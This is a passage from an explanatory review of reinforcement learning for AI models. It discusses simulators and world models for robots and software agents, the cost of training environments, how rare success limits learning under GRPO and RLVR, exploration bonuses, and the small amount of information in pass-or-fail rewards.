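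The gap between simulation and reality depends on the method as well as the task. *DexSim2Real* (2026), a study of robot hands, reports that a policy trained with ordinary random variation stacked objects 88.5% of the time in simulation but only 58.3% in reality. The paper's own method, which uses AI models to guide the variation, succeeded 93.1% of the time in simulation and 85.7% in reality. Simulated demonstrations can also compete with real ones. In *MolmoB0T* (2026), some policies trained on them did better over 120 real-world trials than a leading policy trained on a large set of real demonstrations.

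### Learned simulators

Writing a physics simulator requires knowing the relevant physics and modelling every object. The alternative is to train a model on recordings of what happened after each action. Such a model, usually called a *world model*, predicts the next observation, and the policy practises on the predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent that learned to obtain diamonds in the video game Minecraft this way. It learned only from recorded play and used 100 times less of it than an earlier OpenAI agent.

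*GroundedDream* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a two-armed robot with four tasks: righting a bottle, grasping a pen, stacking cups and inserting a test tube. For each task, a policy trained on 10 human-operated demonstrations made 80 attempts on the robot. The researchers used recordings of those attempts to train a world model that generates video of what the camera would see. A second model assessed from the video whether the task had succeeded, and its output was the reward. All the reinforcement learning took place in generated video.

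The policy succeeded in 31% of 200 physical trials before this practice, 39% after practice in an ordinary world model, and 51% after practice in an improved one. The improved model's extra training compared several seconds of generated video with a recording of what the same actions actually did, and penalised errors such as an object jumping into the gripper before contact. The difference between 39% and 51% is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.016). However, the trials used only five object placements per task, so they provide little evidence of how the policies would cope with other arrangements.

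World models often overestimate success in situations missing from their data. In a separate test on a simulated benchmark, Liu and colleagues moved a bowl outside the range of positions used in training. The policy failed all 25 attempts, but the ordinary world model predicted 36% success, while the improved one predicted 4%. These errors are a problem for reinforcement learning because the policy changes as it learns and may reach situations the recordings don't cover.

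Other results are similarly mixed. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success rates in its world model and on a real robot, but across only six combinations of task and policy. When a policy learned from the successful attempts in the world model, its success rate rose from 71% to 91% with fixed starting positions, but only from about 73% to 77% with random ones.

A language model can play the same role for software by predicting what a terminal or website would display next. Alibaba's *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) trained one on more than 10 million recorded interactions. The model then simulated 4,000 environments for an office-style assistant that had not appeared in its training. Practicing in these environments raised an agent's scores from 65.4 to 69.7 on one benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. Using a general-purpose model as the simulator produced almost no gain.

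The simulator also needs enough information about the situation it simulates. For agents that use software tools, *Qwen-AgentWorld* found that plain simulated practice lowered the score on one benchmark from 32.4 to 31.5. Adding detailed instructions on how the simulator should respond, including instructions to return deliberate errors and incomplete results, raised the score to 36.1.

A practice environment can get facts wrong and still teach a skill, provided the skill works the same way there as in the real world. *Qwen-AgentWorld* gives an example from web search, which its model simulated less accurately than anything else it was tested on. The researchers had the model invent fictional worlds and search results consistent with them. Agents that practised there scored 50.3% on a benchmark of real web research, against 45.6% for agents trained with a live search engine. In a fictional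 world the agent can't answer from memory, so it has to search. The simulated results also withheld full answers, so the agent had to open pages and combine sources.

Some learned simulators replace systems that developers cannot access. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) builds such simulators from logs of past interactions. Across multi-step tasks, actions chosen in these simulators remained valid in the real system more often than actions chosen in simpler language-model simulators.

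### Predicting the result of a slow experiment

Learned simulators can also speed up tasks with slow results. Yang, Sarwar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models*, trained agents to do machine-learning research, where testing each proposed solution means training another model. A single GPU can generate text for many agents at once, but each experiment needs its own sandbox and its own computing time. They therefore had a language model read the proposed solution and predict its score. They write the predicted score for an attempt τ as

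r̂(τ) = r(τ) + b(τ) + ξ(τ)

where r is the true score, b is a systematic error and ξ is random noise that averages to zero. If b is never larger than B and the noise has a standard deviation of at most σ, they show that the expected shortfall from the best possible policy after T updates is at most

ε(T) + O(B²) + O(σ²)

The first term is the shortfall that training on real results would leave. The other two are the price of using predictions, and O(·) means "at most proportional to". Smaller updates reduce the effect of the noise, but neither smaller updates nor longer training removes the effect of the systematic error. (The proof assumes a smoother objective than neural networks guarantee.)

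The remedy is to run about 10% of the groups for real. The training software uses these results to correct the predicted scores, and gives the real results more weight when the predictions become less accurate. Training ran three to four times faster than standard training and did at least as well. The method works only if the result can be predicted from the proposed solution. It also needs some real results, so for a ten-week experiment the first correction would arrive after ten weeks.

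### The physical world

Practising on the real equipment avoids the simulation gap, but it is slower and takes more equipment and labour. A robot moves in real time, running attempts in parallel requires more robots, and someone usually has to put the objects back. In the physical trials by Liu and colleagues, an operator restored the objects and reset the arms before every attempt. If an attempt and its reset took one minute, a single robot would need ten years of continuous work to make 5.3 million attempts. A humanoid can also fall, so it needs closer supervision.

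Resets also affect what the policy learns. GRPO compares attempts at the same task. Rayyan and colleagues note that starting each attempt from an identical state takes almost no effort in simulation but is infeasible in reality. If one attempt begins with the bowl slightly closer, it may succeed for that reason, and the update will reinforce whatever the robot happened to do.

Learning on real robots is still possible. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) started policies from random behaviour, without demonstrations, and rewarded them only through a model that watches video and estimates progress. The policies learned 24 of 40 tasks across four simulators and a real robot. *WorldSample* (2026) used a world model to get more training data from each physical attempt, which raised average success on five real-robot tasks to 82%, from 56% for an existing method given the same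 number of demonstrations. Both methods learn individual laboratory tasks, and behaviour learned on one workbench may fail on another.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) says that a robot can improve through its own practice only if it has practical ways to explore, receive rewards and reset. Many slow tasks that involve no robot don't meet these requirements. A manager who reorganises a department may wait a year for the results, and cannot then restore the department and try something else. A faithful simulator would solve the problem, but building one requires knowing how the staff would react. The laws of motion supply much of the knowledge needed to simulate a robot, whereas a simulator of the department could draw only on records of past reorganisations, few of them comparable.

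Physical and slow tasks lag mainly because AI systems can't attempt them often enough, even when success is easy to recognise, as when placing a cup on a shelf. Progress depends on better simulators, or on policies that need less practice because they have already learned related skills.

### How developers build environments

Much of the work is making existing tasks run reliably. Prime Intellect's release combines 23 collections containing about 365,000 tasks: 198,000 in software engineering, 137,600 in web search and 28,600 on the command line. Each collection originally had its own setup and scoring scripts. The release gives them a common interface but keeps the original scoring.

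Many of the software tasks were broken. Prime Intellect checked several collections by applying the known correct fix, which should pass the tests, and by changing nothing, which should fail. One collection shrank from 4,703 tasks to 2,232. Another fell from 32,079 to 6,275, partly because the software for whole programming languages didn't run. The total of 365,000 includes all 32,079 of those tasks, and some collections have not been checked yet, so the number of sound tasks is lower.

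Software failures during training cause a different problem. One OpenEnv maintainer was training a model to paint watercolours with code, and found that the system gave a score of zero whenever the drawing software timed out or the scorer was unavailable. This penalised the model for paintings that had not been scored. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the maintainer fixed this by excluding those attempts from the group.

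Automatic generation produces tasks in large numbers. SWE-smith, one of the collections in the release, put bugs into working software and kept the tests that caught them, yielding more than 80,000 tasks. Terminal-Lego used language models to turn questions from the programming site Stack Overflow into about 13,800 command-line tasks. Generated environments need heavy filtering because the model that writes them can make mistakes in both the environment and the checker.

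Another approach is to adapt environments that already work. *EnvHarness* (Huang, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model studies an agent's attempts, identifies a weakness and changes the task to target it. If the task is to put a clean mug on a desk, the system might hide the mug in a drawer so that the agent has to search for it. It can also restrict the agent's actions, or make the task easier by washing the mug in advance. The original checker still scores the result.

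The gains from reinforcement learning in these adapted environments were modest. Compared with training in the original environments, success on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, rose from 81.4% to 87.9% on familiar types of task but fell from 89.6% to 88.8% on unfamiliar types. On an online shopping benchmark, success rose from 66.0% to 67.4%. The method also requires an existing environment and checker, so it can't extend training to kinds of work that nobody has simulated.

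### What a task costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees said a task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though unusually complex software engineering tasks can cost $20,000. Exclusive rights multiply the price by four or five. An imitation spreadsheet program or website can support hundreds of tasks, which spreads the cost of building it, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

The computing cost can be just as large. Erdil and colleagues expected attempts to reach 500,000 tokens each by mid-2026. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts at one task would cost $480, and using the task in five training runs would bring the total to $2,400. They concluded that developers should spend a few thousand dollars on each task, since a cheap, uninformative one wastes the computing power spent on it. Their company sells environments, so it would benefit if developers agreed. The estimate also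 depends on the number of attempts, and the total falls to $600 with 16, the number used in the R1-Zero run.

These prices are small beside the budgets of the leading AI companies. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, and a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on research computing in 2026. Their interviewees were more worried about quality. They said it was fairly easy to find experts to write tasks, but hard to manage them and check their work.

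## How rare success can be before learning stalls

A policy that never succeeds at a task may learn nothing from millions of attempts, because it has no successes to reinforce. Early learning therefore depends on *coverage*, the probability the base model already gives to successful attempts. At 1% coverage, the policy succeeds about once in a hundred attempts before training begins.

### Why a huge search space can be manageable

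The number of possible answers is a poor predictor of coverage. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ possible positions, and Hassabis estimates that an average protein has 10³⁰⁰ possible shapes, yet AI systems play Go better than any person and predict most protein structures well.

Suppose a task has 20 steps with 10 options at each step, and only one sequence of choices succeeds. A policy that picks at random succeeds on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. In the same search space, a policy that picks the right option 80% of the time at each step succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰ = 0.0115, or about once in 87 attempts. The last column below shows the expected number of successes in 5.3 million attempts, the number made in the R1-Zero run, if the policy never improved.

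| Chance of the right option at each step | Chance of getting all 20 right | Successes in 5.3 million attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random) | 1 in 10²⁰ | 0 |
| 50% | 1 in 1.05 million | About 5 |
| 80% | 1 in 87 | About 61,000 |
| 95% | 1 in 2.8 | About 1.9 million |

AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, owed its initial chance of winning to records of human games. One neural network learned from these records to predict the moves of strong players, so the program could concentrate on a few plausible moves instead of the 200 or so that the rules usually allow. That network then improved by playing against earlier versions of itself. Another network learned to estimate who would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to follow every line of play to the end.

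AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, used no human games and began with random play. It could learn this way because Go is a two-player game. When a policy plays a copy of itself, one side wins every game, so even a very weak player wins half the time. The opponent also improves at the same rate as the policy, which keeps the games informative. Most tasks have no such opponent, so a model that can't fix a software bug has no successful fixes to learn from.

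AlphaFold learned to narrow down a protein's possible shapes from known structures rather than by trial and error. It also used the sequences of related proteins, which give clues about which parts of a protein lie close together. It predicts a new protein's shape directly from its sequence, so AlphaFold is not evidence that a policy can learn from rare successes.

### The chance that a group teaches anything

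GRPO learns from a group of attempts only if some pass and others fail. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, call such a group informative. If each of n attempts succeeds independently with probability p, all of them pass with probability pⁿ and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of an informative group is therefore

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

A group of attempts at a task is informative when it contains both successes and failures. If a model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, a group of 8 is informative about 8% of the time and a group of 64 about 47% of the time.

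| Success rate p | Group of 8 | Group of 64 | Group of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 99% |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 40% |
| 0.0001 | 0.08% | 0.6% | 5% |

The formula is symmetrical, so a task the policy passes 99% of the time is as uninformative as one it passes 1% of the time. In the training run by Pu and colleagues, groups in which every attempt failed disappeared within about the first 10 of 90 steps. Groups in which every attempt passed then replaced them. The hardest tasks stayed informative longest.

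Larger groups are more likely to be informative, but they use more attempts. In 6,400 attempts at a task where p = 0.01, the expected number of successes is 64, however the attempts are divided. Splitting them into 800 groups of 8 gives about 62 informative groups, while 100 groups of 64 give about 47, because the larger groups often contain several successes.

### The base-model barrier

In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) prove how the amount of training needed depends on coverage in a simplified setting. The policy generates a response of N tokens, each from k possibilities. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, which earns a reward of 1, and any other response earns 0. The policy is linear, so it learns only how to weight a fixed set of features, as if training changed only the last layer of a language model. A margin γ measures how clearly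 those features separate the right next token from the wrong ones.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response probability α, and the aim is to raise this to 1 − ε. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the number of rewards needed is about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

The term 1/α is the average number of attempts needed to get the first success. It is 100 when coverage is 1% and 10,000 when coverage is 0.01%. Because it rises in proportion to rarity, some quite rare successes are still within reach, though they take many attempts.

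The barrier appears on prompts where the base model does no better than guessing. If a response has N tokens with k options for each, a random one is correct with probability 1/kᴺ. So 1/α is kᴺ, and each extra token multiplies it by k. With 10 options and 20 tokens, 1/α is again 10²⁰.

A training set usually mixes prompts with good coverage and prompts with almost none. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu describe this mixture with a *likelihood quantile*, the coverage level that a given fraction of prompts fall at or below. If 5% of prompts have coverage of 0.001 or less, reducing the error rate to 5% takes on the order of 1,000/γ² rewards. Reducing it further requires succeeding on some of those low-coverage prompts, and if the base model is only guessing on them, the number of rewards needed grows exponentially with the length of the response.

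The paper also proves that, in the worst case, no algorithm that is given only final rewards can avoid this difficulty. Better pretraining on the same examples can't avoid it either, because in this setting the number of worked examples needed to raise coverage above guessing on the hardest prompts is also roughly enough to reach the target error without reinforcement learning.

Process rewards, which score each intermediate step, avoid the barrier because the policy can learn one step at a time. In the 20-step task, it can try options for the first step until the checker accepts one, then keep that choice and move to the next step. A random policy needs about 10 tries per step, or 200 in all, instead of 10²⁰. In the general result, kᴺ becomes N × k. The base model needs only a reasonable chance of getting the next step right after a correct beginning, even if it has almost no chance of producing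 the whole answer.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested this on synthetic sequences of 128 tokens, with 32 options for each token. They used 32 kinds of prompt, and on four of them the base model's coverage, or chance of producing a correct sequence, was below 10⁻¹². After 4,000 updates with 1,024 samples each, the model trained with final rewards still scored zero on all four, while training with process rewards raised the average score on them.

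The test on real models is less conclusive. Qwen3-8B did better than its base model on 500 mathematics problems, but both models failed all 64 attempts at some of them. A model with a true success rate of 1% would fail 64 times in a row about half the time, so these results can't distinguish a low success rate from zero.

The theory is stricter than practice in some ways. Real problems usually have many acceptable responses, which raises coverage. Language models also change their internal features during training, so practice on one problem may make success on another more likely. But the proofs assume process rewards that are always correct, and few tasks have a checker that can judge every step without error.

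### Counting successful groups

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured how much success a training run needs, using a puzzle simple enough to calculate the odds exactly. An obstacle such as a locked chest blocks the way out of a room, and the player has two tools, for example a key and a hammer. Normally the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In a few games the rule has changed, so the key never works and the hammer does. A failed key looks the same under either rule.

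If 5% of chests have changed, one failure with the key raises the probability that this chest is one of them to 21%, and a second failure raises it to 57%. Switching to the hammer is better once the probability is above about 44%, so an ideal player switches after the key fails twice.

The researchers trained small language models from scratch on 9 million games each, so they could control how often the training data showed someone switching after two failures. This ranged from once in 23 such decisions to once in 23,000. They then trained each model further with a simple form of GRPO, usually for 102,400 attempts, with a reward of 1 for leaving the room within a step limit.

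Models that had seen plenty of switching became more decisive. In one set of runs, the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures rose from 56% to 77%. The probability of choosing it after a single failure, when trying the key again is still the better choice, fell from 22% to 10%.

When the models had seen a switch in at most 1 of 232 decisions, none of 90 runs learned it. Training lowered the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half. The key often worked, so a group of attempts could contain both passes and failures without including a success with the hammer. Training on such a group reinforces whatever the successful attempts did, which may be the old habit.

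Almost every run learned to switch tools either for all nine rules tested or for none. Of 210 runs at different levels of rarity, 53 learned to switch for all nine, 138 for none, and 19 for some. In one run, the policy never tried the hammer on a particular rule, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Its successes on the other rules had taught it the general skill of trying the other tool after the usual one fails.

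To predict which runs would learn, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues counted the groups expected to contain at least one success with the new action. If a single attempt at problem i has probability qᵢ of switching in time and winning, the expected number over a whole run with groups of n is

D = Σ [1 − (1 − qᵢ)ⁿ]

where the sum covers every group, including repeats of the same problem. The base model supplies every qᵢ, so D is known before training starts. Across 400 runs, the odds of learning were even when D was about 35. They were about one in ten when D was 10 and nine in ten when D was 80.

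The total number of attempts would not have predicted which runs learned the switch. Runs with groups of 256 on 400 problems used the same 102,400 attempts as runs with smaller groups and found the hammer about as often, but only 1 of 10 learned the switch, compared with 9 of 10 for groups of 4 or 16. A second successful attempt in a group adds little to the first. The number of distinct problems doesn't predict learning either, since all 10 runs with groups of 256 learned the switch when they saw the same 400 problems eight times each.

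At the level of rarity where every run had failed, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave 20 runs four or eight times as many attempts. Fifteen of them learned the switch, almost exactly the 15.1 that the count predicted. For a switch ten times rarer, the count implies that a run would need about 40 times the original number of attempts to have an even chance of learning it.

In one long run, 9 of 10 models learned the task, but only 3 of 10 did when the researchers split the same total budget into eight runs that each started from the base model. Practice gradually makes success more likely even before a model has clearly learned the task, and restarting loses that progress. Near the threshold, the outcome also depends a good deal on chance, so one failed run is weak evidence that a model can't learn a task.

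The threshold of 35 successful groups is specific to this puzzle and training method. The researchers changed the method in twelve ways, over 910 runs, and the number of successful groups always predicted learning better than the number of attempts or problems. But lowering the learning rate doubled or tripled the number of successful groups needed, and dividing rewards by their standard deviation, as ordinary GRPO does, raised it by about half. A curve fitted to results from some settings could not predict results for settings outside their range.

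The largest model had 85 million parameters, about a hundredth the size of the small open models in most of the other experiments described here. The researchers hoped to repeat the test on OLMo-3-7B, an open language model, but it could not play whole games reliably enough to train. The number of groups containing the desired kind of success is therefore a good thing to measure, but nobody knows how many such groups a large model would need.

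### New abilities or sharper old ones

The puzzle models learned to do reliably what they had once done very rarely. Researchers disagree about whether RLVR gives large language models new abilities in this way or only makes them quicker to find answers they could already reach.

The argument took its current form in 2025 with *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, by Yang Yue and colleagues. They used a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its expected pass@k on that problem is

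1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

and the score for a benchmark is the average over its problems. Trained models did better when k was small. As k grew, the base models caught up and often overtook them. Yue and colleagues concluded that training mostly makes existing solutions more likely, and can make some of them disappear.

Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, these rates are 95% and 0%. Pass@1 rises from 16% to 47.5%, but pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%, because the base model almost always solves B at least once in 256 attempts and the trained model never does.

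Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found that a likely cause of stalled learning is a loss of variety in the model's answers. They compared the problems solved during training with those solved by sampling the unchanged base model the same number of times. Training solved problems faster at first but eventually solved fewer. The model being trained also gave fewer distinct answers than the base model to problems it had never solved. Those problems produce no reward signal, so the loss of variety must have spread from the solved ones.

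However, pass@k may overstate how well base models reason. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and a model with hundreds of tries can reach the right one through bad reasoning. In the training sets used by Song and colleagues, the base models gave fewer than 50 distinct answers per question on average, even after many attempts, so a model could plausibly get the right answer by luck.

In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) reply that better steps can add up to a new ability. They trained models only on single operations in four invented or disguised algebraic systems, then tested them on problems that chained two to five operations. In one system, based on the Enigma cipher machine, each letter stands for a number from 0 to 25. The model adds two three-letter settings position by position, wrapping round after Z, so ACZ plus BBC gives BDB.

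A base model failed some problems in all 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of them at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. If a model gets each of five steps right 30% of the time, it completes the chain with probability 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. If it gets each step right 70% of the time, that probability rises to 17%. Success on the full problems correlated with the product of the step probabilities, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

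This shows that RLVR can produce reliable success on problems that looked impossible, without any training on those problems. The base model may still have had a small chance of solving them, since a model with a true success rate of 0.24% would fail 128 times in a row about 73% of the time. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some operations they had already mastered, though this mostly did not happen with the Qwen models.

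Another reply is that standard training leaves out the problems that matter most. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sorted training problems by how many attempts the current model needed before its first success, up to 256. In each round, they gave the model a teacher's solutions to 10 problems it had solved only after many attempts and 10 it had not solved at all. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to suit its new level. They repeated the process three times.

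Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, the curriculum raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the base models had left 538 test problems unsolved after 256 attempts, and the curriculum made 226 of them solvable. The trained models also failed on 38 problems that the base models had solved, so 350 remained unsolved.

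This is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning itself, because the teacher's solutions gave the models information that their own attempts had not produced. The result for ordinary RLVR is roughly what Yue and colleagues would expect, but it varied a great deal. On the MATH500 benchmark, ordinary RLVR lowered pass@256 from 73.6% to 55.4% for a Llama model but raised it from 91.7% to 96.4% for Qwen3-8B, where it beat the curriculum.

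Pu and colleagues also say that their training takes a model beyond what the base model can do. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated everyday apps. The trained model completed 86.9% of one set of test tasks in a single run, while the base model completed 58.9% at least once in four runs. Four runs is a weak test, because Yue's base models caught up with the trained models only after many more attempts.

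Part of the disagreement is over whether an ability means any chance of success or reliable success. No amount of sampling can prove that a base model had no chance of solving a problem, but RLVR plainly makes some successes reliable. Reliability is the better standard for automation, because a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts is useful only if something can pick out the right attempt. Yue's results still matter for further training, because a policy whose attempts have become less varied has fewer rare successes to build on.

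### Ways to make success less rare

Demonstrations raise coverage directly. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce an exact line from the film *Forrest Gump* and rewarded only the complete line. Some models first practised imitating the line. The table shows how often each model produced it before and after reinforcement learning.

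| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-8B, after imitation | 42.8% | 100% |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |

Qwen3-8B, the largest of these models, learned nothing without demonstrations, so size did not make up for missing coverage. Qwen2-7B showed no improvement for about 40 steps and then learned quickly. Demonstrations must come from someone who can already do the task, so they aren't available for a problem that nobody has solved.

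A curriculum gets the first successes from easier tasks. It can start with short problems, as Wang and colleagues did with single operations, or start the policy close to the end of a long one. In the 20-step task, a random policy that begins with 19 steps completed succeeds one time in ten. Once the policy has learned the last step, training can move the starting point back one step, and repeat. Starting near the end requires an environment that can restart from a late stage and some way to reach that stage.

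The difficulty of the training problems has to suit the model's current ability. Cai and colleagues kept easier problems in the mix while the model still couldn't solve most of a training set, because the hardest problems alone would have produced many groups of attempts that all failed. They moved towards harder problems as the model became reliable on the easier ones. A curriculum also depends on skill at easier problems carrying over to harder ones. Practice at adding numbers helps a model with long sums, but practice at guessing four-character passwords doesn't improve its chances of guessing a 20-character one.

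Partial credit gives training a way to rank attempts even when all of them fail. Clay and colleagues tested it on one AIME problem, which asks how many pairs of whole numbers satisfy an equation. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training. Rewarding only the right answer raised this to 10.2%. When a judge model also gave credit for reaching any of five parts of the known solution, the rate reached 92.2%.

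In another version of the experiment, the model was first trained to avoid the correct answer, which reduced its success rate to zero. Partial credit then raised its average reward to about 0.6, but the model still never gave the correct answer. The 92.2% result also comes from training and testing on the same problem, with a reward tailored to its solution, so it is weak evidence about other problems.

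Partial credit can also reward near misses too much. On the film line, Clay and colleagues rewarded responses that were only a few edits away from the correct text. This raised Qwen3-1.7B to nearly 50%, but a model already trained to imitate the line produced exact copies less often than it did under the all-or-nothing reward. Pu and colleagues found that giving credit for each test passed lowered the final score by 1.8 points. Their groups were large enough to include complete successes, so partial credit was less necessary.

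Exploration bonuses reward a policy for trying something different. Song and colleagues keep a count N of how often the policy has given each final answer to a question, and add a bonus in proportion to

min(1, 1/√N)

A new answer gets the full bonus, and an answer the policy has given 100 times gets a tenth of it. The update adjusts only the reasoning before the final answer, to stop the policy from getting the bonus just by changing the number at the end.

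The simple version solved more training problems but did not consistently improve results on new ones. The researchers suspected that it sent the policy back to answers already known to be wrong. Subtracting a constant from the bonus fixed much of this problem. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns a bonus until the policy has given it four times and a penalty after that. Another version penalised repeated answers within a group. Both changes beat ordinary GRPO on nearly every measure from pass@1 to pass@32.

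Counting works for mathematics because there are few distinct answers to count. Two computer programs are almost never identical, so a count would treat nearly every program as new. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, use the model's own internal activity instead. They average the numbers in its last layer over a whole response to get a vector h, and give the response a bonus in proportion to

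hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h

where Σ is a matrix built from the vectors of all the responses in the group. The bonus is large when a response points in a direction that the others barely cover. It therefore reflects differences that the model itself represents, which may include a different method of solution as well as different wording.

On AIME 2024, a Qwen model trained with a bonus for unusual attempts solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the version trained with GRPO alone did in 256. Tuyls and colleagues found that, given many attempts, a model trained with GRPO alone solved fewer problems than the base model, as Yue and colleagues had also found. Adding the bonus removed this loss. However, unusual attempts are not necessarily better. If the task were to guess a random password, a bonus would keep the policy from repeating its guesses, but there would still be far too many to try.

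Larger groups are the simplest remedy. For small p, Pu and colleagues suggest choosing the group size from

n ≈ ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p)

where τ is the desired chance of an informative group. For τ = 80%, a task with p = 0.05 needs about 32 attempts, and one with p = 0.01 needs about 160. They used 32 on AppWorld. Cutting this to 8 lowered the final score by 16.4 points, and leaving out the hardest tasks lowered it by 6.

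In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, larger groups did worse, but the two studies held different things fixed. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fixed the total number of attempts, so larger groups meant fewer groups. Pu and colleagues fixed the number of updates, so their runs with groups of 8 made only a quarter as many attempts as the runs with larger groups. Some of the 16.4-point difference must come from the extra practice. A fairer test would give the smaller groups four times as many updates.

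Larger groups also make rare successes more influential. The advantage of a lone pass is √(n − 1), which rises from 2.65 in a group of 8 to 7.9 in a group of 64, so one lucky attempt can dominate the update for that task. No practical group is large enough for very rare successes. At one success in a million attempts, a group needs 1.6 million attempts at a single task to have an 80% chance of being informative. For the random policy in the 20-step example, it needs about 1.6 × 10²⁰.

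## What long tasks cost to learn

A long task can take a lot of compute to learn, even if the model succeeds half the time and training has plenty of successes to reinforce. The model may write a million tokens in one attempt, and the checker returns only a single pass or fail.

### The information in one verdict

Information theory measures how much someone learns from a result when they already know the odds. A result with probability q carries −log₂ q bits, so unlikely results carry more. If a policy passes a task with probability p, the average information in a verdict is the *binary entropy*

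H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, a pass and a fail each carry one bit, so H is at its maximum of 1 bit. At p = 0.01, a pass carries 6.64 bits but happens on average once in a hundred attempts, while a fail carries 0.0145 bits. H is then 0.01 × 6.64 + 0.99 × 0.0145, or about 0.08 bits.

An attempt that took 10,000 tokens yields 0.0001 bits per token at a 50% success rate and 0.000008 at 1%. The table also includes the cost of generating the tokens at $15 per million, the price Erdil and colleagues used.

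| Tokens in one attempt | Bits per token at 50% success | Cost per bit at 50% success | Cost per bit at 1% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | $0.15 | $1.86 |
| 100,000 | 0.00001 | $1.50 | $19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.000001 | $15 | $186 |

A verdict is worth as little at 99% success as at 1%, which makes the last stretch of reliability expensive to learn.

These are upper limits, since an update may not use all the information in a verdict. If every attempt in the R1-Zero run had been graded only pass or fail, the whole run would have supplied at most 5.3 million bits of information, or about 0.7 megabytes, which is less than many phone photographs take up.

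### The comparison with next-token prediction

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared these figures with pre-training in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's site. There, the model predicts the next token of an existing text and then sees the right answer, so it gets feedback on every token. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 16 bits of information, but Ord estimates that the model gains about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training, because the context makes the next token fairly predictable.

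For reinforcement learning, Ord assumed at least 10,000 tokens per attempt, since DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 on an AIME problem and a later version used about 23,000. The ratio of three bits per token to 0.0001 bits per token is 30,000 to one. For software tasks that take a person an hour or two, Ord guessed that an attempt uses a million output tokens, which raises the ratio to 3 million to one. Ord's summary gives a range of 1,000 to 1,000,000 for the ratio.

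The ratio compares how much feedback each method supplies, but as Ord concedes, some feedback is far more useful than the rest. Whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while much of the web is detail like the exact wording of a hasty comment. A few bits can also make a large difference if the model already knows several approaches and only needs to find out which works. In principle, picking one approach out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits.

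Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found signs of this kind of selection. They trained a Qwen model on mathematics and compared its solutions before and after training. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the base model's 16 responses used three strategies, while the trained model's 16 responses all used the same one of those three. Overall, about 13% of the trained model's responses used a strategy that the base model had not used on the same question, although 16 responses are too few to show that the base model never would.

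Ord suggests that reinforcement learning has succeeded on so little feedback because it improves models a lot in the areas it covers and only a little elsewhere. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another.

The results from Cheng and colleagues partly support this. Training on mathematics always improved performance in mathematics, but when a Qwen model and a Gemma model were trained on the same problems, one often got better at other subjects while the other got worse. Imitating worked mathematics solutions also damaged other skills, and made the Gemma model worse at everything outside mathematics. Narrow training material can therefore narrow a model's skills even when every token provides feedback.

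### Which step earned the reward

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps to fix a bug, and one mistaken step makes the tests fail. Identifying that step takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits of information, but the pass-or-fail result gives at most one bit. Working out which steps deserve credit or blame for a result is called the *credit assignment* problem.

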